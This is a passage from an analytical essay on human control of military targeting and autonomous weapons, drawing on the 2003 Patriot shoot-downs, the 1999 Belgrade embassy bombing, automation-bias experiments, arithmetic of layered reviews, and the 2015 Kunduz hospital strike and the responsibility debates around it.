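| Fix | Analysts supply coordinates | Crew and analysts identify the object | Munition compares readings with its target profile | Computer classifies the object |
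| Track | Not needed | Crew | Munition | Computer |
| Target | Commander approves this object | Commander or crew clears this object | Commander approves a type, area and period before launch | Commander sets the rules beforehand, and the computer ranks threats |
| Engage | Pilot releases the bomb | Crew fires and guides the missile | Munition dives | Battery fires unless an operator vetoes it |
| Assess | Staff, from later images | Crew, by camera | Staff, if another sensor can see the place | Operators, by radar |

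With the automatic battery, as with the loitering munition, people approve only a description, and a machine does everything from finding to engaging.

### The last decision and what can still be stopped

| Case | Last human decision needed for the strike | Time from then to impact | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb | Pilot releases it | About 40 seconds | Nothing, if the bomb has no data link |
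| Remotely piloted aircraft | Crew fires, then keeps a laser on the target | About 25 seconds from firing, but only moments from the last guidance | The hit, until the last few seconds |
| Loitering munition | Crew launches it | Minutes, or up to two hours in the example of the six munitions | The whole search, while the data link works |
| Automatic battery | Operator puts it in automatic mode | Seconds to days | A launch, for a few seconds, and any later launches |

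By rough calculation, a bomb falling freely from 7,500 metres takes about 39 seconds to land, ignoring air resistance, and a missile averaging 300 metres per second covers eight kilometres in about 27 seconds. Many drone-launched missiles home in on a laser spot that the crew holds on the target. If a child comes into view, the crew can move the spot to an empty field, and the missile will follow it if it has time to turn.

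Human control should not be ranked by how much time a weapon leaves people to change their minds. The bomb leaves the least time, but somebody studied and chose the place it will hit. The crew of the loitering munition, which leaves the most time, can have two hours in which to recall it without learning of a reason to do so.

Whether recall is useful therefore depends largely on what the crew can see. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the display and controls as the operator's means of monitoring a weapon, and of overriding or deactivating it when conditions on the ground no longer match the plan. The six munitions, for example, might each send the crew a picture before diving. If the picture arrives ten seconds before the dive and two munitions find radars at the same moment, one operator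 has five seconds for each.

The link can also fail. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, lists reasons why live supervision may be impossible, including enemy interference and having more weapons than people can watch. Commanders can then set conditions in advance under which the weapon must abort. For example, someone has to decide before launch whether a munition that loses its link should continue or abort. Aborting protects civilians better, but it also gives any enemy with a jammer an easy way to stop the attack.

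Outsiders often can't tell how much control a weapon's operators have kept. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out its missions entirely, but the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

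### When the earlier stages hardly happened

The missile launcher is a typical dynamic target, and forces shorten the steps that should precede an attack to fit the time available. The North Atlantic Council may have named launchers in advance as *time-sensitive targets*, priority targets that forces should attack quickly. The category, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list are therefore settled. But nobody has spent months analysing what this launcher contributes to the enemy's war effort, and no working group has reviewed it. Vetting may consist of two people looking at a video image, and validation may consist of a short conversation between a duty officer and a lawyer.

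In a dynamic attack, every step formally takes place, perhaps within ten minutes. But there may be no earlier judgement about the particular target, so either the last people involved make it or nobody does. This is a serious difficulty for the distributed view, under which the person at the end doesn't have to judge the target because others already have. The F-16 pilot above the clouds could rely on earlier judgements. To determine who controlled a dynamic strike, we have to establish what staff did for that target rather than infer it from the phases in the doctrine.

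Loitering munitions suit a campaign that has run out of prepared targets, because they can already be overhead when a launcher appears. But there may then be no human judgement about the particular object, because staff had no time to make one beforehand and no crew makes one at the moment of the strike.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Air defence is where armed forces have the most experience with machines that run the whole sequence. The best-documented failures involve the Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

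On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, known as "identification friend or foe", and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory causes:

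- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace.
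- The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

People had made most of these mistakes before the Tornado appeared on the screen, which supports the distributed view's advice to look beyond the final decision to fire. But the inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A better decision in the last minute could therefore have prevented the shootdown despite all the earlier mistakes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence.

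Eleven days later, near Karbala, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre. The command centre made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two missiles to be launched, and the pilot died.

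The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the two mistaken engagements on poor electronic identification, weak information sharing between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the conditions. It recommended giving operators more control. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate was roughly one in 20,000, close to the rate required of the six loitering munitions in the earlier example. But Patriots had only nine enemy ballistic missiles to engage, so two of the eleven targets they engaged were friendly.

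Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

### Bode and Watts on nominal control

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) places the Patriot in a wider pattern. It uses open sources to catalogue the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. It records how each system changed with upgrades, how fast it reacts and how many targets it can handle at once, and treats the last two as rough indicators of how much room is left for human judgement. It then examines five shoot-downs: the two Patriot cases, an Iranian airliner that an American warship destroyed in 1988, Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in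 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 near Tehran in 2020.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over particular targeting decisions has in some situations become meaningless. Operators who used to run the system now watch it. They have little to do for long periods, then only a few seconds to question a computer whose reasoning they may not understand. For control to be real, Bode and Watts argue, operators must understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around them, and be able to question its output. They also argue that decades of such practice have quietly led governments to accept a small human role as normal, even while diplomats negotiate a higher standard.

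The shooting down of Flight PS752 shows how little a formal human decision may involve. Iranian forces had warned the crew of a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, to expect cruise missiles. When the airliner appeared, the crew tried to ask superiors for permission to fire but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. They fired two missiles, killing all 176 people on board.

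The study shows persuasively how badly placed such operators can be, but it is less persuasive that automation is the cause. Bode and Watts chose accidents, so their cases can't show how often operators prevent one, or whether crews with less automation would make fewer mistakes. The official Patriot accounts describe people firing or ordering fire, though less trust in the machine might have saved the Tornado. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, and they don't know which mode the launcher that hit MH17 was using. The American warship's instruments displayed the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew disregarded them, so more trust in the machine might have saved the airliner.

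### Are air-defence systems a fair comparison?

Defenders of the distributed view can reply that air defence is a poor model for planned attacks. A missile may arrive within seconds, which leaves no time for target development, so Ekelhof excludes self-defence. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system and judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Boardman and McNeish likewise name close-range defence as a case where people may have to exercise control in advance.

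Adding a human check can also make a weapon too slow to use. After the shoot-downs, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from air force controllers before firing. Bode and Watts cite John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who judged that this "took Patriot out of the fight" because crews had too little time to ask for authorisation.

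The reply works for the refinery terminal, which staff can study for months and which won't attack anyone in the meantime. It is much weaker for the loitering munitions, whose targets may be less urgent than an incoming missile but which also strike whatever matches a profile. An overly broad profile led to the attack on the Tornado, and a munition with the same fault would make the same kind of mistake. Speed also doesn't fully explain the Tornado case, since a minute was long enough for waiting to help. If the need for speed justifies automatic fire, that justification doesn't apply when a commander can safely wait.

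### Finding out what the attack did

Commanders use the results of assessment, the sixth phase, to adjust their goals and tasks when the cycle returns to the first phase. The day after a strike on the refinery's loading terminal, a satellite image might show that the bombs had wrecked the loading equipment. Staff would have to wait three weeks to learn whether the trains had stopped for that long. They might never learn whether this slowed the offensive, because the army could have had other fuel or been slowed by other problems. Ekelhof similarly notes that when an attack is meant to weaken public support for a regime, observers can't measure a change of attitude until it affects behaviour.

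Civilian harm is harder still to assess from the air. An image may show a collapsed roof but not the people underneath it, so assessors may have to visit the site, which is often impossible in enemy territory. If they rely on aerial video alone, they may count only the casualties that someone happened to see. A loitering munition destroys its own sensor when it strikes, so its users may not know what it hit unless it sends back a last picture or another sensor or observer is watching the target.

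Poor assessment can distort decisions throughout the targeting process. Official figures from the 1991 Gulf War credited the Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put its success rate below 9 per cent. Bode and Watts attribute the gap partly to officials counting an interception whenever a Patriot exploded within lethal range of a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the Scud. The publicised success encouraged the army to use the Patriot's automatic mode again in 2003, with less experienced and less trained crews.

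Accurate feedback helps only if someone acts on it. The electronic identification system had performed badly in many training exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

### Can people control a process without feedback?

Engineers distinguish *open-loop* control, such as a heater on a timer, from *closed-loop* control, such as a heater with a thermostat. The timer works as long as the person who set it predicted the weather correctly. A single strike on a known building can be under human control in the open-loop sense. People choose the building, and the strike has the effect they intended if their information is right.

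A targeting process that runs for months needs more than this because its forecasts will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a force launches 200 loitering munitions and 20 of them hit civilian vehicles. Assessors who can't visit the sites discover only five of these mistakes, so planners believe the error rate is 2.5 per cent when it is 10. If their limit is 10 per cent, they may think they can search an area four times as large. With the same density of traffic, the true chance of a wrongful strike would rise to about one in three, and assessors would again miss most of the errors.

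The planners in this example set every limit, and each launch complies with their orders. They control the munitions' instructions but not how much harm the process causes, because they can't see that it has exceeded the limit they chose. So a process without reliable feedback is not under control as a whole, even if people control some of its individual strikes. People who hold the distributed view have particular reason to accept this conclusion, since they locate control in the process. Feedback isn't sufficient for control, though, because commanders may receive accurate reports of civilian deaths and change nothing.

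### American civilian-harm offices in 2025 and 2026

The United States had built an organisation to supply some of this feedback. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, also called for better planning before attacks, including live maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Little of it was left by March 2026. In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme.

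Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, found that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database as part of the cuts and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Such an assistant could help a small staff read reports faster, but it can't visit a bombed house or interview the neighbours. Without good records, staff will also find it harder to notice that several strikes went wrong for the same reason.

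The Pentagon still does some assessment. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excluded air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. That is plausible, though some of these officials may be defending their own work, and there is no way to test what would have happened with the programme in place.

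In September, a multinational group that the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in combat. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation attended. Two weeks earlier, they had written that criticism might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

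## Whether many human checks add up to control

Before a bomb falls on the refinery's loading terminal, analysts, vetting staff, lawyers, a targeting board, a commander, weaponeers and an aircrew have all worked on the attack. Their number gives supporters of the distributed view some reassurance that a mistake is unlikely to get past them all, but extra people help only if they notice mistakes that the others miss.

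### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose several reviewers check a list of proposed targets one after another, and reviewer *i*, tested alone, catches a share *cᵢ* of the errors. A share of 1 − *cᵢ* gets through. The checks are independent if an error that has slipped past one reviewer is no harder than any other error for the next reviewer to catch. In that case, the share that survives *n* checks is the product:

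(1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × … × (1 − *cₙ*)

With three independent checks that each catch 80 per cent, the surviving share is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose the second and third reviewers rely on the same faulty record that misled the first. If they catch only 5 per cent of the errors that reach them, the surviving share is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 18 per cent. For 1,000 nominations that contain 20 errors, these illustrative numbers give the following results:

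| Arrangement | Errors that survive | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|
| One check that catches 80% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Three independent checks that each catch 80% | 0.8% | 0.16 |
| Three checks that rely on the same faulty record | 18% | 3.6 |
| Three independent but careless checks that each catch 40% | 22% | 4.3 |

When all three reviewers use the faulty record, the second and third together prevent, on average, less than half a wrongful approval. It would take 32 such reviewers to match one independent reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors. Yet the paperwork would show three signatures beside each target, just as it would for three independent checks. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each could catch 80 per cent of the errors and still miss nearly the same ones as the others.

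The last row shows what could happen if reviewers relax because they know others are also checking. If each catches only 40 per cent of errors, three together let through slightly more than one careful reviewer.

Extra checks also stop some good targets. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 980 sound nominations that reach them, they turn away about 140 in all. A commander who is short of targets may then press the reviewers to approve more.

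### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Late on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. NATO had meant to hit the headquarters of Yugoslavia's Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a military purchasing agency about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress that July in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). He said an intelligence officer had the right street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but had to turn it into coordinates.

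None of the officer's three maps identified the directorate's building. *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, which Under Secretary Thomas Pickering presented in Beijing in June 1999, describes how the officer estimated its location. The officer took buildings with known addresses about a mile to the east, including the Hyatt Hotel, and drew parallel lines from them across to Bulevar Umetnosti. This method wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way on parallel streets. Soldiers use such techniques to find a rough position on the ground, but the techniques are not accurate enough for choosing a building to bomb.

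The wrong location then passed every later check:

| Check | What people relied on | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Three CIA meetings | The target package | Nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building |
| Database review at US European Command | Coordinates that a mapping analyst had entered | They only confirmed that two sets of coordinates matched |
| Search for protected sites nearby | Databases of embassies and other sites | The databases still had the embassy at its old address, about four miles away |
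| Study of satellite images | Views from above | They saw no flag, seal or other sign of an embassy |
| Pentagon review | The target package | They assumed the location was correct |
| Aircrew | The coordinates | They could not identify the building at night from high altitude |

Tenet called the database review "circular". The search for protected sites should have been a separate safeguard, but the State Department admitted that the target and "no-hit" databases were "not independently constructed", so both contained the same outdated address. At the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, officials said the main map, from 1997, also showed the embassy at its old site. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and its address was in the phone book, but the reviewers didn't ask the diplomats or look it up.

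Many of the reviewers seem to have done their jobs. Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress that staff had asked the right questions about the directorate, such as whether it was a lawful target and whether destroying it would help (*Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, 1999). But a lawyer who catches 80 per cent of legal errors may catch none of the errors in a map reference. The formula therefore needs a separate catch rate for each type of error, and the rates for map reference errors were close to zero in this case.

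One person did have independent information, an intelligence officer who was not working on the target but heard about it by chance and remembered that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. The officer telephoned the task force in Naples on 4 May and that evening found information that supported the doubt about the building, but left for training without passing it on. Back at work on 7 May, the officer learned that the attack would take place that night. The officer couldn't reach the original contact and spoke to someone else in Naples, when the bomber was already on its way. The people in Europe understood the officer to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate. The doubt never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the attack.

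Hamre said that the embassy was the only one of more than 900 targets that staff had misidentified during target development. At the time, investigators had not yet explained 14 of the war's 30 cases of unintended damage. The Independent reported that the embassy was also the only target the CIA nominated in the campaign, which makes the record on other targets less relevant. The agency had no written procedures for such work. Past success may even have weakened the checks, since the State Department says that locating so many targets correctly had given staff high confidence in the system.

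All these accounts come from the government that made the mistake and draw on the same investigations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. But they are unflattering enough to be credible. Hamre said senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had described how the analyst found it. His suggested remedy would not have required extra reviewers.

### Do people question software?

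In Belgrade, people failed to question a colleague's work. When the first judgement comes from software, automation bias may make reviewers accept it too readily. They may also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In each of ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

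The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than 2 points. People who got all five practice rounds right switched 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

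Switching is a poor measure of bias because the advice was sometimes right. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had little reason to trust their own answer over anyone else's. The study is therefore a weak test of whether people defer too much, but it is fairly realistic for a reviewer who can't tell from the screen what an object is.

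Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

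The cadets were clearly harder to mislead, but this doesn't mean they caught 92 per cent of the AI's errors. Some had probably made the same mistake before the AI gave its advice, and so had no reason to switch.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high. The researchers say they looked at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the analysis includes 516 cadet trials, nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice (five rounds each, with advice in about four-ninths of them). It therefore seems to count many rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's own answer, so there was nothing to reject.

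Military education may explain why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but the study can't establish this because the academy selects its students and the two groups took the test three years apart. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether AI or human, as well tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but in a real headquarters the description may come from the company that sold the software.

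Both experiments resemble the "fix" step of an attack, especially an air-defence crew's decision about an approaching aircraft. They also somewhat resemble target development when an analyst quickly accepts or rejects a label on a drone image. They are much less relevant to vetting a refinery, where analysts have months to look for other evidence, or to a board where a lawyer can question an intelligence officer. Neither experiment had several reviewers check the same advice in turn, and neither tested whether people notice when the software fails to flag something, which is the main danger when software filters intelligence.

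Better software may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose, again for illustration, that software and a human reviewer each independently catch 80 per cent of errors, so that 4 per cent get through. If an upgrade raises the software's rate to 90 per cent but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 50 per cent, 5 per cent get through. A force that tested only the software would record an improvement even though more errors got through overall.

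Reviewers may also be following orders, since military procedures could instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues point out. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted, and that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

### One label, four systems

The checks become harder to separate when several systems pass information to one another. Imagine a force protecting an airfield from rockets. A detection program searches drone video for launchers, a ranking program orders them by urgency, an assignment program chooses a weapon for each, and a loitering munition carries out the attack. A person works beside each system.

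The detection program labels a lorry carrying a drilling rig as a rocket launcher, with 70 per cent confidence. The analyst looks at a blurred image, sees a long tube on a lorry and accepts the label. The ranking program receives only the word "launcher" and ranks the lorry first because the airfield is within range. A targeting officer agrees that a launcher there would be an urgent target. The assignment program picks a munition that can arrive in four minutes, and another officer confirms that its warhead can destroy a launcher. The munition then finds an object that fits its target profile, while an operator who can abort the attack watches.

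Everyone after the analyst has made a sensible decision about a launcher, but nobody has checked again whether the lorry is one. The label also makes the mistake harder to catch, because it hides the uncertainty and leaves everyone less time, as a launcher might be about to fire. If the 70 per cent figure is accurate, three out of ten objects with such a label are something else, but the later screens show only a launcher. The label may also lead to a larger warhead than anyone would consider for an ordinary lorry.

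The munition's sensor might provide an independent check if it measured something the drone's camera could not. If engineers trained both systems on similar pictures, the munition would probably repeat the drone's mistake, and the operator might take the match as confirmation. Near Karbala in 2003, matching reports from Patriot units similarly gave their crews false confidence.

The links also spread the effects of a mistake to other targets. The munition sent to the drilling rig is no longer available for a real launcher. If the analyst notices the error two minutes later and corrects the label, the attack may continue because the assignment program has already copied the old label. Somebody has to know which later orders depended on it and be able to cancel them.

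The distributed view is useful here because it directs attention to the analyst and the label. An investigation of only the munition and its operator would miss the most important mistake, which happened earlier. Even Article 36, which wants human control over individual attacks, doesn't think an autonomous weapon has to be a single object. In its briefing note for talks in Geneva, *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, the organisation objects to wording that could require all of a weapon's functions to be in one physical unit. All four systems in the example might therefore count as parts of one autonomous weapon.

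A check at the end can still be necessary. If the munition sends a clear picture before it dives, the operator may see the drill and abort. The operator would then be the only person after the analyst to get new evidence about what the object is.

### Bode's distributed agency

Bode defines human agency as the ability to make choices and act on them. In Bode's account, agency becomes distributed when people work with AI, meaning that the decision emerges from the interaction and belongs wholly to neither side. Bode places these interactions on a spectrum, from those where people retain most of the room for judgement to those where the machine's output largely determines what happens.

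This sounds like Ekelhof's account but supports a more worrying conclusion. Ekelhof describes control spread among many people, some of whom use machines, whereas Bode describes agency spread between people and machines, so each new connection may leave people with less of it. In the airfield example, the ranking program also changes the officer's task, because the officer now judges a launcher's position on a list instead of a lorry in a field. This complicates the plan to give machines the tasks they do best and keep the rest for humans, which military planners often assume is possible.

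Bode recommends that armed forces map where each interaction falls on the spectrum and decide which they can accept. A shift towards the machine may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets. In a later paper, Bode adds that armed forces should specify what each person is there to do, such as correct errors, stop the system in an emergency or slow a decision. These tasks need different information and powers. The operator watching the munition could stop it in an emergency, but has little chance of correcting a mistake in an intelligence file.

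The spectrum has no scale, so a commander can't use it to decide how to combine four interactions, or how far towards the machine end is too far. Counting how often people overrule the software won't settle this either, because an officer who never overrules it may be inattentive or may be working with excellent software. A more direct test is to plant known errors in an exercise and see who finds them.

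### What each check needs

In the airfield example, the four people would need roughly the following:

| Check | Independent evidence | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The original video and a different kind of sensor | Enough to see the object from another angle | To withdraw the label from every connected system |
| Ranking | The program's confidence and the reasons for the label | Enough to query the analyst | To suspend the target, not just move it down the list |
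| Weapon assignment | A recent image of the surroundings | Enough to repeat the estimate of civilian harm | To refuse every available weapon |
| Engagement | A live picture of the object | Enough to recognise it before the dive | To abort without asking permission |

Planted errors can also show whether the checks are independent. Suppose an exercise contains 100 planted errors, and the analyst and the ranking officer, working separately, each find 80. If the officer finds about 16 of the 20 that the analyst missed, the two checks are close to independent. If the officer finds only one of them, the second check adds almost nothing. The planted errors have to include mistakes in shared databases, or the exercise will not test for the kind of failure that led to the embassy bombing.

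Checking targets may take less time than commanders think. If an analyst needs six minutes to compare a fixed target with a recent image and an independent map, one analyst can check 80 targets in an eight-hour shift. Five could check 400 a day, which is about the average rate of the American campaign against Iran. If each check took half an hour, the force would need 25 analysts. These figures are rough and leave out breaks and difficult cases, but a large campaign could probably give each fixed target at least one independent check. For a rocket launcher that may fire within minutes, however, the force has to prepare its evidence and limits beforehand.

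Authority depends partly on what happens to a target while a question about it remains unanswered. In Belgrade the target stayed on the list while the intelligence officer looked for someone to convince. Under a rule that suspended any target with an open question about its location, the telephone call on 4 May could have stopped the attack three days before the bomber took off. The rule would also sometimes delay strikes over mistaken doubts. For an office building, which could not move, a few days' delay would have done little harm.

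## Who is responsible when decisions are spread among many people

When dozens of people make separate decisions about an attack that goes wrong, it can be harder to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Each person contributes and knows only a little, and can point to someone else who contributed or knew more.

In the case of the radar in the school yard, the engineer can say that the munition correctly recognised a military radar. The lawyer can say that the no-strike list showed no school there, the commander that the engineer and the lawyer both approved the launch, and the crew that they launched what the commander ordered. All four may be telling the truth. One of them may have been careless and investigators can't establish who, a problem that better records would solve. But if each did an adequate job, investigators will find nobody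 to blame even with a perfect record of the decisions.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Governments in the Geneva talks agree that people must answer for what autonomous weapons do, but lawyers mean several things by "responsible".

| Kind | Who answers | What somebody must have known or controlled |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation. Their acts count as the state's even if they exceeded their orders, and usually nobody need have intended the breach. |
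| Command responsibility | A commander with effective control over people who commit crimes | The commander knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. |
| Individual criminal responsibility | Whoever committed, ordered or assisted the crime | Usually intent and knowledge, though some war crimes judgments have accepted recklessness. |
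| Disciplinary liability | A member of the armed forces | The person broke a duty or an order. Carelessness can be enough. |

State responsibility is the easiest to apply to autonomous weapons, because a state is responsible for its army's launch of a munition, whatever the crew expected. Command responsibility is harder to apply, because it makes commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates, and a munition can't commit a crime. A commander who launches one therefore has to answer for the launch itself, and a prosecutor would normally have to prove what the commander knew and intended then.

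Governments could punish somebody anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that this may be unfair and hard to enforce in court, because criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship destroyed the main building of a trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, ran the hospital. People made every decision in the attack, which involved no autonomous weapons.

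The Taliban had seized the city five days earlier, and American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake it. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the hospital had been on the American no-strike list for almost a year. MSF (2015) reports that it sent the hospital's coordinates again on 29 September and that the US Defense Department and the US Army confirmed receiving them. The military investigators found that at least 35 people had received the coordinates by email. But the staff and lawyers who reviewed the plan to retake the city never considered the no-strike list, and their procedure didn't require them to.

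The gunship took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing. Its headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to an officer on board, but a communications system on the aircraft failed and nobody checked that the email had arrived. The email reached the officer's computer on 4 October.

Over Kunduz, the crew moved away from a threat on the ground, which made their sensors less precise. An air controller with the American ground commander then radioed the coordinates of a government compound that Afghan troops planned to raid. The coordinates were accurate, but the crew's sensors pointed to an empty field. The crew looked for a likely compound nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres away. The navigator asked whether this was the target. The controller asked the commander, who asked the Afghans, and 15 seconds later the answer came back yes. Neither the controller nor the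 commander could see the hospital.

The crew had a chance to correct the mistake. When the aircraft moved back overhead, one of them entered the coordinates again and saw a different compound, the right one. The navigator asked for a description, and the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital roughly matched, so the crew went back to it. One of them complained that the controller was "being very vague".

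At 2.08 a.m., 68 minutes after first seeing the hospital, the crew opened fire. They had seen nine people there and no hostile act. The ground commander had declared the nine hostile and justified the attack as defence of an Afghan convoy. The convoy was still nine kilometres from the compound it was going to raid, and the crew could see that nobody was attacking it. Firing on the building to prepare for the raid would have required approval from the top commander in Afghanistan, which the ground commander didn't have.

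A minute before the first shot, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, but nobody there plotted them. MSF staff started telephoning at 2.19. By 2.25 staff at one American headquarters had realised that the target was a hospital, but the ground commander did not give the order to stop until 2.38, after the crew had fired 211 rounds. MSF's review estimates that the attack lasted about an hour.

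The American investigators counted 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders' *Marking 10 years since the US attack on Kunduz hospital* (2025) gives the final toll as 42 people: 24 patients, 14 staff members and four people who were looking after patients.

### Who answered for it

People at every level of command knew the hospital's location, but the crew choosing what to fire at did not. The ground commander acknowledged that he might have received the coordinates during the fighting. The investigators found that he and the aircraft commander each had a "duty to know" that the compound was protected, and the means to find out. They rejected the strict view that responsibility depends only on what each person actually knew, which would excuse almost everybody when knowledge is divided this way.

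That duty was a basis for discipline. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016) says the investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct justified considering action against them. Senior commanders removed an officer from command, issued reprimands, ordered retraining and sent three of the aircrew to boards that would review their flight certification. When the findings came out, the Press Herald reported that nobody had faced criminal charges.

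Central Command accepted that some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but said that people typically reserve "war crimes" for intentional acts and that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. Doctors Without Borders (2016) replied that an attack need not be intentional to be a grave breach of the law, and called the punishments "out of proportion" to the deaths.

Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* explains the choice of administrative measures partly by the conclusion that the errors were unintentional. This argument is stronger against a charge of deliberately attacking a hospital than against charges over other conduct. The investigators found that the ground commander "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by authorising an offensive strike, which he could have done without meaning to hit a hospital.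 American military law also punishes some negligent conduct, so the lack of intent to attack a hospital didn't by itself rule out every criminal charge.

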